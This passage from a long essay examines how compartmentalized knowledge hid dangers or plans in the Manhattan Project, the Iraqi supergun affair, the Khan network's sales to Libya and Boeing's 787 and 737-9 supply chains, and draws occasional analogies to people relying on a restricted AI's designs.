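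The physical remedies were simple. The staff had to put cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, into the solutions and keep the boxes far enough apart. A colonel wanted Feynman to give the staff these rules without the reasons. Feynman replied that people could not follow a set of rules unless they understood how the rules worked, and that Los Alamos would not accept responsibility for the plant's safety unless he could explain them. The colonel thought for five minutes and agreed.

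After the briefing, staff at Oak Ridge formed groups to make their own calculations and began to redesign the plant. Feynman returned some months later to review the drawings. The engineers told him that the design would stay safe if any single valve stuck. He couldn't read the symbols, so he pointed at one that might have been a valve and asked what would happen if it stuck. The engineers traced the pipes and told him he had found a flaw. His question was lucky, but the engineers could work out the answer because they now knew what they were trying to prevent.

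A "need to know" rule depends on someone higher up knowing what each person needs to know. The Army officers at Oak Ridge couldn't judge this because they did not know the crucial fact themselves. The physicists who knew it were in New Mexico and had never seen the containers. If a restricted AI gave a plant's staff correct handling rules without the reasons, the staff might similarly be able to follow the rules but not notice a case the rules had missed.

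Segrè and Feynman had power as well as knowledge. Oppenheimer had told Feynman exactly what to say if he met resistance, and the plant could not run safely without the calculations Feynman had brought.

### Did ignorance slow the work?

Leo Szilard, a physicist at Chicago who had helped Albert Einstein write his 1939 letter warning Roosevelt about atomic bombs, complained that compartmentalization slowed the work. Groves defended it because he feared that an enemy could piece the project together from stray phrases and names, and because he thought people did better work when they stuck to their own jobs. The two men disliked each other, and neither was impartial. In another interview published by Voices of the Manhattan Project, Groves said that Szilard wanted to replace the scientists directing the research with a committee that he would dominate.

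The official history of Los Alamos, which Hawkins wrote in 1946, contains good evidence for Szilard's complaint. In June 1943 the Army allowed a few named people at Los Alamos and Chicago to exchange information about chemistry, metallurgy and some nuclear properties, but not about the design of the production reactors. Only three people at Los Alamos could learn when large amounts of uranium-235 and plutonium would be ready, and the estimates they received that summer were vague and contradictory. The laboratory's Governing Board declared that scheduling was impossible under these conditions and that unnecessary delays would certainly follow. In November the Army finally let Oppenheimer visit the plants at Oak Ridge. The Los Angeles purchasing office, another product of secrecy, had also caused delays that a review committee considered serious and avoidable.

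Feynman's other story is about the group that ran calculations for the bomb on IBM punched-card machines. The Army had picked clever young men with engineering ability from high schools around the country, sent them to Los Alamos and told them nothing. They punched numbers they didn't understand into cards and finished three problems in nine months. When Feynman took over the group, Oppenheimer got special permission for him to explain what the numbers were for. The young men were thrilled to learn that they were fighting the war. They started working at night without supervision, invented better methods and finished nine problems in the next three months.

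That would be nine times the earlier rate, though elsewhere in the memoir a colleague puts the group's output at nearly two problems a month, which would make it about six times. It is hard to know how much of the improvement came from the explanation. Feynman had just replaced a supervisor who, he says, had stopped supervising anybody, and the group also learned to run two or three problems through the machines at once. Still, people can hardly invent a better way to do a calculation if they don't know what it is for.

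Nichols told a story that suggests the opposite. When the Oak Ridge operators took over machines from the Berkeley physicists who had started them up, the operators produced more than the physicists had. If the needle moved, an operator turned the knob and went back to her knitting, while a physicist would also wonder why it had moved and start fiddling.

Both stories can be true, since operators could turn a knob without improving on their instructions, while the methods of calculation badly needed improvement. Much of the project was more like turning knobs. Goldberg (1995), in *Groves and the Scientists*, argues that Groves understood the scientists' work to be crucial but only one of many critical components. Construction and plant operation employed far more people, most of whom could do their jobs well without knowing the project's purpose. But operators who never wondered why the needle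 moved could not discover errors in the plan.

Oppenheimer wanted the scientists at Los Alamos to discuss their work openly, and the Army allowed this within the site in return for isolation and stricter controls on outside contact. Many of the scientists he hoped to recruit had already done other war research and had seen what happened when a laboratory restricted the flow of information. Their new research was in a barely explored field, where nobody could anticipate many of the problems, let alone decide in advance who would need which facts.

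A weekly colloquium was at the centre of this arrangement. Regular attendees got a generally complete and accurate picture of the laboratory's problems and progress. Hawkins and colleagues concede that the colloquium was the hardest channel to justify on narrowly technical grounds and seemed the greatest security hazard, but they write that its value lay in maintaining a sense of common effort and responsibility. Speakers sometimes left out quantities to limit the risk. Only staff with scientific degrees or equivalent training could attend, which helps explain why Feynman's young men worked in the most open part of the project without knowing what they were calculating.

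Fuchs's espionage gives Groves's side some support. According to Shapin, Fuchs gave the Soviets a great deal of information about the bomb's design but seems to have known little about the production of plutonium. That is roughly what one would expect if scientists shared information freely within Los Alamos but not between sites.

### Dissent among people who knew

Organised opposition to using the bomb came from people who knew what the project was for, but most of those who knew did not object. Los Alamos had the freest discussion, yet few of its staff questioned whether to continue once Germany was close to defeat. Byers (2002), in *Physicists and the decision to drop the bomb*, names Joseph Rotblat, who left the laboratory in late 1944, as a notable exception. Feynman later told the BBC that in the rush to finish he had forgotten to think about why he had joined. The young men in his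 computing group had worked harder after learning the project's purpose.

Most of the dissent came from Chicago, where the main technical problems were largely solved by 1944 and people had time to talk about what would follow. But for security reasons, the Army ordered the younger scientists there to meet only in twos and threes. John Simpson, one of them, recalled not knowing that senior colleagues such as Szilard and the physicist James Franck were already exploring the same questions. For a time, compartmentalization kept the critics apart from one another as well as from everyone else.

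Szilard first tried to reach Roosevelt. He prepared a memorandum in March 1945, warning that the bomb could leave American cities open to attack in later years, and Einstein wrote to the President asking him to see Szilard. The letter lay unopened on Roosevelt's desk when he died. Szilard then met James Byrnes, soon to be Truman's secretary of state, who thought that having the bomb would make the Russians more manageable.

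Meanwhile Stimson had set up a group to advise Truman, called the Interim Committee because he had formed it without Congress's knowledge. On 1 June it recommended using the bomb against Japan as soon as possible. Byers writes that historians believe Truman made his decision later that day.

Seven members of the Chicago laboratory, including Szilard and chaired by Franck, set out their objections in a report dated 11 June. The Franck Report, as it became known, argued that by making a surprise attack on Japan the United States would lose public support around the world, start an arms race and make international control of nuclear weapons harder to achieve. It proposed a demonstration in an uninhabited area instead. Compton had told senior staff that the Interim Committee existed, but apparently not that it was going to advise immediate use. The seven were therefore probably arguing against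 a decision that they did not know Truman had made.

Compton sent the report to Stimson with a covering memo that Byers thinks was meant to blunt its effect. He assured Stimson that a panel of four scientists would soon respond. Compton was on that panel, along with Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi and Ernest Lawrence. Four days later the panel answered that it saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use".

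That summer Szilard organised a petition to Truman. He thought it would matter for many of the scientists to go on record as morally opposed to the bomb's use, whether or not they could prevent it. *SECRET REVEALED AFTER 18 YEARS*, a 1963 newspaper report based on the Manhattan Project's files, disclosed that the scientists' petitions never reached the President. The Army dropped the bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki on 6 and 9 August.

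Historians still dispute whether the bombs were necessary to end the war without an invasion, so the dissenters were not clearly a check that should have succeeded. Someone who thinks Truman decided correctly can still be troubled that the petitions did not reach him. The Chicago scientists knew the purpose of the work and were as able as anyone to predict an arms race. But they had little power, and less by 1945 than before. At Oak Ridge, Feynman could insist on explaining the danger because the plant needed his calculations. The Chicago scientists had already delivered most of what the Army needed from them, and classification prevented them from appealing to the public. If they had threatened to stop work in 1942, Groves might have had to listen, but at that time they feared a German bomb and wanted the project to succeed.

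The people who had both knowledge and power had strong reasons to continue. In March 1945 the undersecretary of war asked Groves whether anyone was "flinching" from using the bomb. Groves said he had heard no such rumours, and that backing out would make a complete mess of everything, including the reputations of everyone who had authorised, urged or even permitted the work. The two men agreed that they would still need to go ahead after Germany's defeat ended the race.

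## The Iraqi supergun and its suppliers

In June 1988 Walter Somers, a steel forger in the English Midlands, became suspicious of an order for large steel tubes and raised it with the government. The tubes were barrel sections for a giant gun that Iraq was building under the name Project Babylon. The operators at Oak Ridge could hardly have given such a warning, because they did not know what their plant was for. The officials Walter Somers warned could have stopped the order, but they advised the company that it didn't need an export licence. Customs officers seized the last tubes in April 1990, after dozens of others had left for Iraq.

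Much of what the public knows about the affair comes from Sir Richard Scott, a judge whose inquiry into British exports to Iraq reported in 1996. The Independent's *'Unbelievable' project and the SIS failure* (1996) reproduces long extracts from his findings on the gun.

### An order in pieces

Gerald Bull, a Canadian artillery engineer, designed the gun at his company in Brussels, the Space Research Corporation (SRC). The Federation of American Scientists describes a segmented barrel 512 feet long, meant to fire a 600-kilogram projectile 1,000 kilometres. Bull also built a smaller prototype. The large gun would have been fixed in place and almost impossible to aim, so its military value was doubtful.

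A barrel made in segments is easy to divide among suppliers. British firms forged the tubes, while firms in Germany, France, Spain, Switzerland and Italy took orders for breeches, recoil mechanisms and other parts. The buyers said the tubes were for a chemical plant, which was plausible for thick steel tubes made to withstand high pressure. Peter Lilley, trade secretary from July 1990, told Parliament that the orders used the number of a genuine Iraqi petrochemical project called PC2. Anyone who checked the number would therefore have found a real project. In his answer, recorded in Hansard on 13 December 1990, Lilley added that his department's export service had promoted genuine PC2 orders to British firms.

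### What made Walter Somers suspicious

Lilley's predecessor, Nicholas Ridley, listed the companies' first approaches to the Department of Trade and Industry (DTI) in a statement in Hansard's *HC Deb 18 April 1990 vol 170 cc1425-32* (1990). In June 1988 Walter Somers asked whether it needed a licence to export metal tubes to SRC in Belgium. In July Sheffield Forgemasters, a larger steelmaker, asked the same about tubes for Iraq, describing them as equipment for making polyethylene. In August Walter Somers made another inquiry, related to the Forgemasters contract.

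Walter Somers had noticed something wrong with its order. A Security Service (MI5) note of 5 July 1988, which turned up in the service's files almost five years later, records that a firm was suspicious partly because SRC had not told it the customer's name or the purpose of the tubes. A change in the specification then led the company's MP, Sir Hal Miller, to approach the DTI on its behalf, according to Lilley's answer of 17 December 1990 in Hansard. A telegram from the American embassy in London, which the Margaret Thatcher Foundation has published, reports Miller's claim that British companies had been worried because the specifications did not match the supposed use.

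These clues existed because the company was given a false account of what the tubes were for, and it could see that the tubes did not match that account without understanding the gun. People building a restricted AI's design might have fewer clues, because a supplier who is given a true but incomplete account of a part's purpose has no mismatch to notice.

Miller told the Commons that he had made the government an offer on Walter Somers's behalf. The company could withdraw from the contract, fulfil it in a way that let the authorities trace it, or carry on. He said he had made the offer to the DTI, the Ministry of Defence and, he believed, a third agency, and had repeated it 12 months later. Companies seldom volunteer to give up an order, so this warning should have stood out from the many vague worries that officials receive from exporters and mostly have to ignore. Tracing the contract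 might have led the authorities to other suppliers and so to more of the plan.

Forgemasters is harder to judge. Ministers reported no similar warning from it, and when a Conservative MP asked Ridley to confirm that the firm had acted in good faith, Ridley said he could not verify this himself. Lilley confirmed in answers on 12 December 1990 (Hansard) that the government owned half of Forgemasters through British Steel when the Iraqi order arrived. Ministers apparently learned nothing from this stake about what the firm was making.

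### Where the warnings went

The DTI could have refused a licence, and it had more of the information than anyone else in government. It had descriptions and drawings from both firms, and it knew that Walter Somers's customer was SRC. Opposition speakers later pointed out that SRC was run by a well-known expert on long-range guns. Walter Somers also reported that it had been approached about aiming equipment. The DTI said it would not license such equipment, but Lilley explained that it took no further action "in the absence of a connection between this and any other orders", even though the same company had been asking about the tubes.

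Scott found that poor record-keeping prevented the DTI's licensing branch from linking the Walter Somers order with the one from Forgemasters. Nobody at the DTI wrote down what Miller and Rex Bayliss of Walter Somers had told them, or what advice the department had given in reply. Officials at the DTI and the Ministry of Defence also failed to keep sufficient records of their own discussions.

According to the Security Service note, Bill Weir, a scientific officer at the Ministry of Defence, looked at the specifications for the Walter Somers order and listed the likely uses as pressure vessels, gun barrels or, less probably, something in the nuclear industry. Scott called it a serious omission, if the ministry did reach this opinion, not to have passed it on. The ministry had no such chance to assess the Forgemasters order. In an answer reprinted in the John Major Archive's *PMQT Written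 Answers* (1990), the Prime Minister said that the ministry and the DTI had both been involved in the Walter Somers case, but only the DTI in the Forgemasters one.

The intelligence agencies may have known more. An officer of the Secret Intelligence Service (SIS, or MI6), whom Scott calls Mr C2, insisted that in June 1988 SIS already had information that SRC was trying to buy Walter Somers tubes "probably intended for use as gun-barrels". If so, SIS did not get the information to anyone who could use it. Passing it on might not have helped either. The Independent's *'Muddled' communications that left officials in the dark* reports Scott's finding that the relevant export licensing official at times could not read intelligence reports because he was still waiting for security clearance.

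Whitehall departments could share and combine information about suspicious exports through the Restricted Enforcement Unit. Scott concluded that Defence, DTI and Security Service officials all failed to use this system in June and July 1988. The unit could examine only what departments brought to it, so an official who held one puzzling fact had to realise that it might matter to someone else.

The government as a whole therefore had enough knowledge to be suspicious, experts who could judge the tubes, and the power to stop them, but these were in different offices. More alarms from the factory floor would probably not have changed this. In terms of the alarm formula, even a very high *p* achieves little if the people receiving the alarms do not compare them.

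### From suspicion to seizure

Scott found that the intelligence services had known of the gun project since at least September 1989. On 5 December, SIS reported in a digest that Iraq was "in the early stages of developing an ultra long-range gun". Margaret Thatcher, then Prime Minister, saw the digest, but the information reached ministers in a shortened form that did not mention British companies, so she learned of the gun without learning that British factories were making it.

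Parts continued to leave Britain until 5 April 1990. Five days later, Customs officers at Teesport detained eight large tubes in crates labelled with the name of a petrochemical project, and Ministry of Defence experts concluded that the tubes belonged to a gun. Why Customs looked at that moment remains unclear. A businessman named James told The Independent that European intelligence services had been hunting for parts of a bigger gun after an Israeli tip-off. He said that, at their request, he had used banking contacts to trace the parts to Forgemasters. If he is right, investigators found the tubes by starting from the gun and working back to its suppliers, rather than by checking licence applications one by one.

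Ministers called the seizure a success, while the opposition said that 44 pieces had already gone. Lord Strathclyde replied for the government in the Lords that the eight seized tubes were the crucial ones and that Iraq could not complete the gun without them. According to Hansard for 18 April 1990, he suspected that Britain was possibly the only country able to make them. If he was right, a refusal in 1988 might have ended the larger project, even though people who carry out part of a harmful plan often say that somebody else would have done it anyway.

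He was apparently right that Iraq could not finish the large gun. The Los Angeles Times' *U.N. Releases Iraqi ‘Supergun’ Photos; Device to Be Destroyed* reports that after the Gulf War, Iraq admitted to United Nations inspectors that it had the smaller gun, with a barrel 14 inches across, and had test-fired it. Iraq also had tubes for the larger gun but had not assembled them. Walter Somers appears to have made the smaller gun's barrel under the order that prompted the warnings.

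### Conflicting accounts

Ridley told Parliament in April 1990 that until a few days earlier his department had not known that the tubes were for a gun, and that the government had "recently" become aware of the project. Lilley repeated in December that the DTI first learned of the military implications that April. Lord Waddington gave a fuller account in January 1992, recorded in Hansard. He said the government had discovered the project in autumn 1989 and its clear connection with British firms in late March 1990, and he admitted that the decision not to require licences had been wrong.

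Miller maintained throughout that he had kept the government informed of the company's concerns. Years later the Scott inquiry heard of a confidential note that Julian Bevan, a government lawyer, had written for Customs. The Herald reported that the note referred to approaches to both departments and seemed to support Miller's account.

Scott largely sided with Miller. He wrote that an accurate answer from Lilley would have acknowledged that the DTI knew in June 1988 that the Walter Somers order had "possible military implications", a finding listed in *100 damning criticisms by Scott that MPs must consider today* (Blackhurst, Cooper and Hellier, 1996). Scott also found that some time before October 1989, well before the date Waddington gave, officials had information suggesting that Walter Somers's tubes were probably for artillery. Somebody had changed "last year" to "recently" late in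 the drafting of Ridley's statement, and Scott judged that the choice of word was deliberate and likely to mislead.

But he found no evidence that officials in 1988 suspected anything like the gun that emerged. "Muddle undoubtedly had a part to play," he wrote, though the failures went beyond it. The affair seems to have involved both ways of losing sight of a plan. Iraq and SRC concealed the gun from the firms, and ordinary division of labour scattered the firms' suspicions across Whitehall. The government later concealed its own record, which made the second failure harder to investigate. The House of Commons Trade and Industry Committee, which reported on the affair in 1992, did not get the full story. The government refused to help two former defence officials give evidence, and James has said he withheld what he knew about SIS.

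### Who had to put the pieces together

Tim Sainsbury, the trade minister, said in November 1990 that exporters had to make a reasonable effort to learn what their products were, and to tell the Department of Trade and Industry (DTI) everything relevant when they asked about a licence. In the same debate, recorded in Hansard, Joyce Quin objected for the opposition that the DTI had reportedly told one of the companies by telephone that it needed no licence, and that Thatcher had later said the company should have applied for one. Quin argued that companies needed far more help from the department if they were to answer for every possible end use.

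Quin had the better argument, at least about Walter Somers. The firm had told officials what worried it and could not have known what other factories were making. The DTI relied on what exporters declared and did not inspect goods unless exporters or Customs asked it to. The firm and the department were each waiting for the other to say what the tubes were for. Lilley defended the department by saying that nobody had given it a full specification of the gun. The exporters could not have supplied one, since they had only their own drawings.

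Customs then arrested Walter Somers's managing director, Peter Mitchell, and charged Christopher Cowley, a metallurgist who had worked for SRC. Bevan advised that a jury was unlikely to convict either man because of the approaches to the two departments. Senior Customs officials opposed his advice, but prosecutors withdrew the charges on 15 November 1990. Greece detained a British lorry driver, Paul Ashwell, and charged him with importing a gun, although the British government did not believe he had knowingly done anything wrong. Walter Somers's warnings eventually helped Mitchell, but other companies might have concluded from the case that it was safer not to ask questions.

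Sainsbury also announced that departments had reviewed their procedures so that licensing decisions would take account of all the relevant information the government held. Scott's findings suggest that this duty was missing in 1988.

### Centrifuge parts for Libya

Libya's secret nuclear programme used a similar division of labour, but no supplier is known to have given a warning. The network of the Pakistani engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan sold Libya equipment for centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning it very fast as a gas to separate its isotopes. A Malaysian factory, Scomi Precision Engineering, made some of the parts. The company said it had thought they were for the oil and gas industry.

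The Malaysian police reported in February 2004 that the factory had made 14 types of component and shipped them to Dubai in four consignments between December 2002 and August 2003. A Swiss engineer who supervised the work took back the drawings when each component was finished, saying he was protecting trade secrets. His explanation sounds like ordinary commercial caution, but removing the drawings left the factory with little that an outsider could later compare with other orders. The police accepted that the company had not known what the parts were for. Their conclusion deserves some caution, since a son of Malaysia's prime minister was a major shareholder in the parent company. It is still plausible, because a machinist who makes a metal casing to a drawing has no particular reason to think of uranium.

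Investigators outside the network pieced the plan together. British and American intelligence had been following the network, and in October 2003 the authorities stopped the *BBC China*, a German-owned ship bound for Libya, and removed containers of centrifuge parts. Boxes on board carried the Malaysian factory's name, which gave the police a lead. They questioned B. S. A. Tahir, the businessman who had arranged the contract, and he described other members of the network.

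Libya renounced the programme that December and opened it to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors could then compare the parts with Libya's account of what it had ordered. They learned that Libya had ordered 10,000 centrifuges of an advanced type and received many parts for them, but not the rotors, the fast-spinning cylinders that are the hardest part to make. The inspectors could not have learned this from the Malaysian factory's records or products. They needed Libya's cooperation to see the whole plan, and got it only after Libya had given the plan up.

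### Controls on end use

Most export controls work from a list of goods. In the supergun case, Strathclyde defended the DTI by saying that the need for a licence depends on the item "and not necessarily on the end user". By that test, a steel tube for a chemical plant needs no licence. *Catch-all controls* are meant to close this gap by requiring a licence for unlisted goods when there is reason to connect them with a weapons programme. A 1994 European Community regulation required a licence for such goods if the authorities told the exporter that the goods might be intended for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or the missiles to deliver them. Exporters who knew of such a purpose had to tell the authorities.

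This might not have stopped the gun. British law already required a licence for gun parts, whatever the destination, but the DTI had difficulty recognising the tubes as gun parts. The 1994 regulation was not a catch-all rule for conventional weapons. Such a rule would have let officials demand a licence based on a suspicion, but they would still have had to connect the suspicion to the order. Walter Somers had already done roughly what such rules require of an exporter.

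Officials can also learn an export's end use too late, or know it and approve the export anyway. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Found to Have Eased Way for Iraqi Supergun* reports that American officials approved the export of computers used in work on the gun. Less than two months later, a CIA report identified SRC as part of Iraq's arms-buying network. In Britain, Scott found that ministers had approved exports of lathes to Iraq knowing that the machines would be used to make shells.

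In April 2004, two months after the Malaysian police report, the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540. It requires all states to adopt effective laws against the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons to non-state actors such as terrorist groups and smuggling networks. States must establish controls on exports, transit, re-export and end users, because plans like Libya's pass through whichever countries check the least. Malaysia passed a law with catch-all powers in 2010.

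A Security Council committee tracks which states have adopted the required measures, and most states have sent it reports. Its reviews show that many more states now have such laws, but a law can go unenforced for years. The shipments these controls have prevented are hard to count, because a buyer who expects a refusal may never apply, or may buy elsewhere. The Libyan case suggests a gap in these controls. A catch-all rule requires a company to act on what it knows or has been told, so if the police were right about the Malaysian factory, the factory could have complied fully and still shipped every part.

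## The Boeing 787 and its supply chain

Nobody hid the plan of the Boeing 787 from the companies that built it. Each supplier knew it was making part of an airliner, and most could have explained what their part was for. Even so, Boeing delivered the first 787 years late, and in January 2013 two of the fleet's batteries failed in a way that none of the firms responsible for them had expected.

Boeing had traditionally designed most of an aircraft's structure itself and hired suppliers to make parts from its drawings. For the 787, it also asked its main suppliers to do the detailed design of large sections, including the wings and much of the fuselage. The columnist Michael Hiltzik, quoted in Columbia Journalism Review, thought Boeing wanted to turn its factory near Seattle into an assembly plant, "bolting together modules designed and produced elsewhere as though from kits".

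Boeing kept the job of integrator. An integrator divides the aircraft into parts, specifies what each part must do and how it connects to its neighbours, and plans the order of assembly. It then has to check the suppliers' work, test the parts together and satisfy the regulator that the whole aircraft is safe. It can do this without designing every part, but it must know enough about each one to notice when a specification leaves something out. Engineers usually gain that knowledge by doing detailed design, where they learn which dimensions matter and what went wrong with earlier versions. When Boeing handed the design work to suppliers, much of this learning moved to the suppliers too.

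### A warning from inside the company

Boeing engineer L. J. Hart-Smith, a senior technical fellow at the company's research unit, argued against this kind of arrangement three years before the 787 programme began. In *Out-Sourced Profits*, presented at an internal symposium in February 2001, Hart-Smith (2001) warned that a company that outsourced most of its work would raise its costs and might eventually go out of business.

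Much of his argument concerns the places where parts meet. Every drawing allows a small error, and if the makers of the parts use the whole allowance, the finished sections may not fit. For example, if ten parts in a row are each 0.2 mm too long, the section is 2 mm too long, although all ten may have passed inspection. The order of assembly also causes problems. In one cost study, Hart-Smith often found that workers could not attach reinforcing strips to a fuselage panel while making it, because the strips would later block access to something on the wing. Someone had saved money on the original design by not planning the whole assembly.

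He also explained how managers could fail to notice the cost. A part bought from a supplier needs a fuller specification than one made in-house, and it also needs transport, inspectors and often technical help. Accountants recorded these costs as overhead on whatever work remained inside the company. That work then looked expensive, which seemed to justify sending more of it out.

Outsourcing also made mistakes harder to correct. About 90% of the suggestions in the cost study could have saved money if they had cost nothing to introduce. Hart-Smith thought few of the one-off costs of introducing them would have been significant if the company had still been doing the work itself.

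He asked where engineers would learn to write specifications once their company had stopped making things. A company that relied on a restricted AI for its designs might face the same problem. Its engineers could judge the first few designs from their own experience, but their successors would have less experience.

Hart-Smith's main evidence was the decline of Douglas Aircraft, whose suppliers, he said, made all the profits on the DC-10 airliner while Douglas absorbed the overruns. He gave no figures, and his concern was more with cost than safety. But the engineers and managers who first heard the paper received it well, according to The Seattle Times' *Boeing buzzes about 'source' of work* (2003). He had the expertise to judge the policy but no power over it. In a footnote he remarked that management's policies were not necessarily those he would have recommended, "had he been asked".

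Jim Albaugh, who was running Boeing's airliner business by 2011, conceded in an interview that the paper was "pretty prescient". He had read it six or seven years earlier, according to *More on Boeing's 787 design process* (2013), which would have been near the start of the 787 programme.

### Delays and buyouts

The programme began in April 2004. The first 787 flew in December 2009 and reached an airline in September 2011, more than three years later than Boeing had originally promised. *An Integrated Outsourcing Framework*, a journal article on the programme, calls it the longest-delayed in the company's history.

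Some of the suppliers' pieces did not fit together, according to the Hiltzik column quoted in Columbia Journalism Review. Suppliers that fell behind also shipped incomplete sections, leaving Boeing's mechanics to finish work that another company had designed and begun.

Hart-Smith had predicted that an integrator would end up rescuing its suppliers. An integrator cannot let a sole supplier fail, because one missing part stops the production line and leaves the integrator owing penalties to all the other suppliers. It therefore pays for the supplier's problems or buys the supplier. In 2009 Boeing bought the South Carolina plant where Vought Aircraft Industries made rear sections of the 787's fuselage. Albaugh said, in an interview that Daily Kos quotes, "We went too much with outsourcing."

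Outsourcing was probably not the only cause of the delays, since the 787 also had a largely composite structure and a novel electrical system. The delays show that people were noticing problems. A section that doesn't fit is easy to notice, and Boeing could hold the aircraft back until it was fixed. The battery was more dangerous because it fitted and passed its tests, which made its problems harder to notice.

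### From Boeing to GS Yuasa

Each 787 carries two identical lithium-ion batteries with eight cells each. The main battery powers selected electrical equipment, and the auxiliary battery starts the auxiliary power unit, a small engine in the tail. On 7 January 2013, after the passengers had left a Japan Airlines 787 parked at Boston, cleaners found smoke in the cabin and a mechanic found the auxiliary battery on fire. Nine days later the main battery failed on an All Nippon Airways flight, which made an emergency landing. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then grounded the American 787s.

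The US National Transportation Safety Board investigated the Boston fire. According to its report, *Auxiliary Power Unit Battery Fire* (2014), one cell short-circuited internally and went into *thermal runaway*, in which heat sets off reactions that release more heat. The runaway then spread to the battery's other seven cells.

Boeing hired the French firm Thales to design the 787's power conversion system. Thales subcontracted the batteries to GS Yuasa, of Kyoto, and the charging system to Securaplane. Boeing wrote the battery's specification with Thales's participation, and remained responsible for integrating and certifying the equipment. Thales had to pass the specification on to its suppliers, manage them and send Boeing their test results. GS Yuasa designed, made and tested the battery. Each firm kept its own intellectual property.

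Boeing required that the battery emit smoke less than once in 10 million flight hours and catch fire less than once in a billion. It identified overcharging as the only way a battery could catch fire. It assumed that an internal short circuit would affect only one cell and that the aircraft's ventilation could deal with the smoke.

The assumption that the other cells would be safe depended largely on one test. In November 2006 GS Yuasa drove a steel nail through a cell of a prototype battery to short-circuit it. The cell gave off smoke and warmed its neighbours, but none of them failed. All three firms concluded that a runaway would not spread. They later mentioned other nail tests, but the NTSB had no documentation of these to review.

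GS Yuasa had carried out the 2006 test at about the temperature of the equipment bay on a typical flight, well below the battery's limit of 70°C. The battery's metal case was not earthed (electrically connected to the airframe), as it would be in the aircraft. Investigators later repeated the experiment under several conditions:

| Nail test | Case earthed? | Temperature | Did the failure spread? |
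|---|---|---|---|
| GS Yuasa, 2006 | No | Typical bay temperature, about 10–15°C | No |
| Japanese investigators | No | 30°C | No |
| Japanese investigators | Yes | 30°C | Yes |
| Japanese investigators | Yes | 70°C | Yes |
| NTSB and Underwriters Laboratories | No | 70°C | Yes |

The five tests suggest that the battery's safety depended on how hot it was and what it was connected to. GS Yuasa could have repeated its original test many times without discovering this. Five tests are too few to show how often a failure would spread, and in the two earthed tests the battery was also connected to its charger, which may have affected the results.

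Boeing also badly underestimated how often a cell would fail. GS Yuasa had about 14,000 similar cells in industrial use, none of which had vented gas or overheated. Boeing used this record to estimate one venting in 10 million flight hours, but nobody documented how conditions in industry compared with those in an aircraft. The 787 fleet had flown fewer than 52,000 hours by the time of the second failure. At Boeing's rate, the expected number of failures was 52,000 ÷ 10,000,000, or 0.0052. If failures occur independently, the chance of two or more is about 0.0052² ÷ 2, or 1 in 74,000, so a wrong estimate is a much more likely explanation than bad luck.

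### What the certification missed

The FAA knew that lithium-ion batteries were prone to thermal runaway. It wrote nine special conditions for the 787's batteries, and the second required a design that ruled out "self-sustaining, uncontrolled increases in temperature or pressure". But Boeing had assumed that a runaway would not spread, so it did not specify how the battery should perform with one cell in runaway. As a result, nobody planned a certification test for that case, and GS Yuasa could meet Boeing's specification with a battery that might burn.

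Boeing's safety assessment did not explicitly state or justify this assumption, so reviewers could not easily challenge it. The reviewers, who included FAA staff and Boeing engineers authorised to act for the FAA, all depended on the same analysis, as the tiers of reviewers at NASA had before the *Challenger* launch. The NTSB attributed the fire to Boeing's failure to require protection against the worst effects of a short circuit, and to the FAA's failure to notice the omission.

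Supervision of the factory followed the chain of contracts. Thales audited GS Yuasa twice and found 11 discrepancies, none directly related to making the batteries. Boeing did not audit the factory before the fire. Its inspector there could check only an agreed list of items and had to report any problem to a Boeing representative in the United States, who would raise it through Thales. The FAA did not audit GS Yuasa either. Its automated system for choosing suppliers to evaluate had not selected the company because the FAA regarded the battery as a redundant system rather than a critical component.

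After the fire, NTSB investigators visited the factory and saw workers flattening the cells' windings in a way that could wrinkle them, and welding that released metal particles near open cells. GS Yuasa's scans of finished cells could not reliably detect either defect. But the French accident investigation bureau, which Thales advised, objected that nobody had found such particles in the Boston battery or proved that wrinkles led to the short circuit. The bureau suspected that brief electrical disturbances in the aircraft might have contributed, and argued that the equipment on Boeing's test flights was too slow to record them. The NTSB agreed that it could not determine what caused the short circuit.

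Two earlier incidents had given some warning. A prototype battery caught fire at Securaplane in November 2006, and a cell vented at another test site in July 2009. Investigators suspected an internal short circuit and a charging problem both times. After each incident, GS Yuasa and Thales redesigned the battery, with Boeing's approval, to control charging better. These changes were sensible, but they did not protect the aircraft from a short circuit with another cause.

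Boeing's eventual solution worked without anyone knowing the cause. Boeing insulated the cells better and put each battery in a sealed steel enclosure with a duct to the outside of the aircraft, so that even a runaway of the whole battery should not endanger the passengers. Only an integrator could have done this, since GS Yuasa had no authority to modify the fuselage. Similarly, when reviewers don't fully understand an AI's design, they could identify its most important assumptions and require that people stay safe if any of them turns out to be false.

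### The door plug

The next failure involved much simpler parts, the four bolts that hold a door plug (a panel that fills an unused exit) in place on a 737-9. The 737-9 is a version of the 737 MAX, the aircraft whose MCAS flight-control function had earlier contributed to two crashes. Spirit AeroSystems, which makes the fuselages of Boeing's 737s, sent Boeing a 737-9 fuselage with some damaged rivets beside the plug. Workers at Boeing's factory opened the plug so that Spirit's staff could replace the rivets, and somebody then closed it without the bolts.

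On 5 January 2024 the plug blew out of Alaska Airlines flight 1282 as it climbed through about 14,830 feet. Seven passengers and a flight attendant suffered minor injuries, according to the NTSB's *In-flight structural failure, Alaska Airlines flight 1282*.

Boeing's procedures called for specific technicians to open or close a door plug, but none of them was working when somebody closed the one that later blew out of an Alaska Airlines plane, according to the NTSB's *Boeing's Inadequate 'Training, Guidance and Oversight' Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout*. Nobody had properly documented the work, so no quality inspector checked it. The NTSB blamed Boeing's failure to provide adequate training, guidance and oversight, according to AirlineRatings' *Boeing Blasted in Scathing Report Over Alaska Airlines Door Blowout* (2025). Jennifer Homendy, who led the investigation, said the deficiencies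 "should have been evident" to Boeing and the FAA, CBS News reported.

Checking the plug, unlike the battery, did not require a specialist. Anyone who looked for the bolts before other workers covered the plug could have seen that they were missing. But the inspectors relied on a record to know that there was something to look for.

### Does common ownership restore sight of the whole?

Boeing announced on 8 December 2025 that it had completed its purchase of Spirit AeroSystems (Boeing, 2025). The $4.7 billion deal brought back operations that Boeing had sold in 2005 (Aviation News Online, *Boeing completes acquisition of Spirit AeroSystems*). Boeing took over all the commercial work Spirit did for it, including 737 fuselages and major structures for the 787 (Centre for Aviation, *Boeing completes acquisition of Spirit AeroSystems*, 2025). Airbus took other parts of the company.

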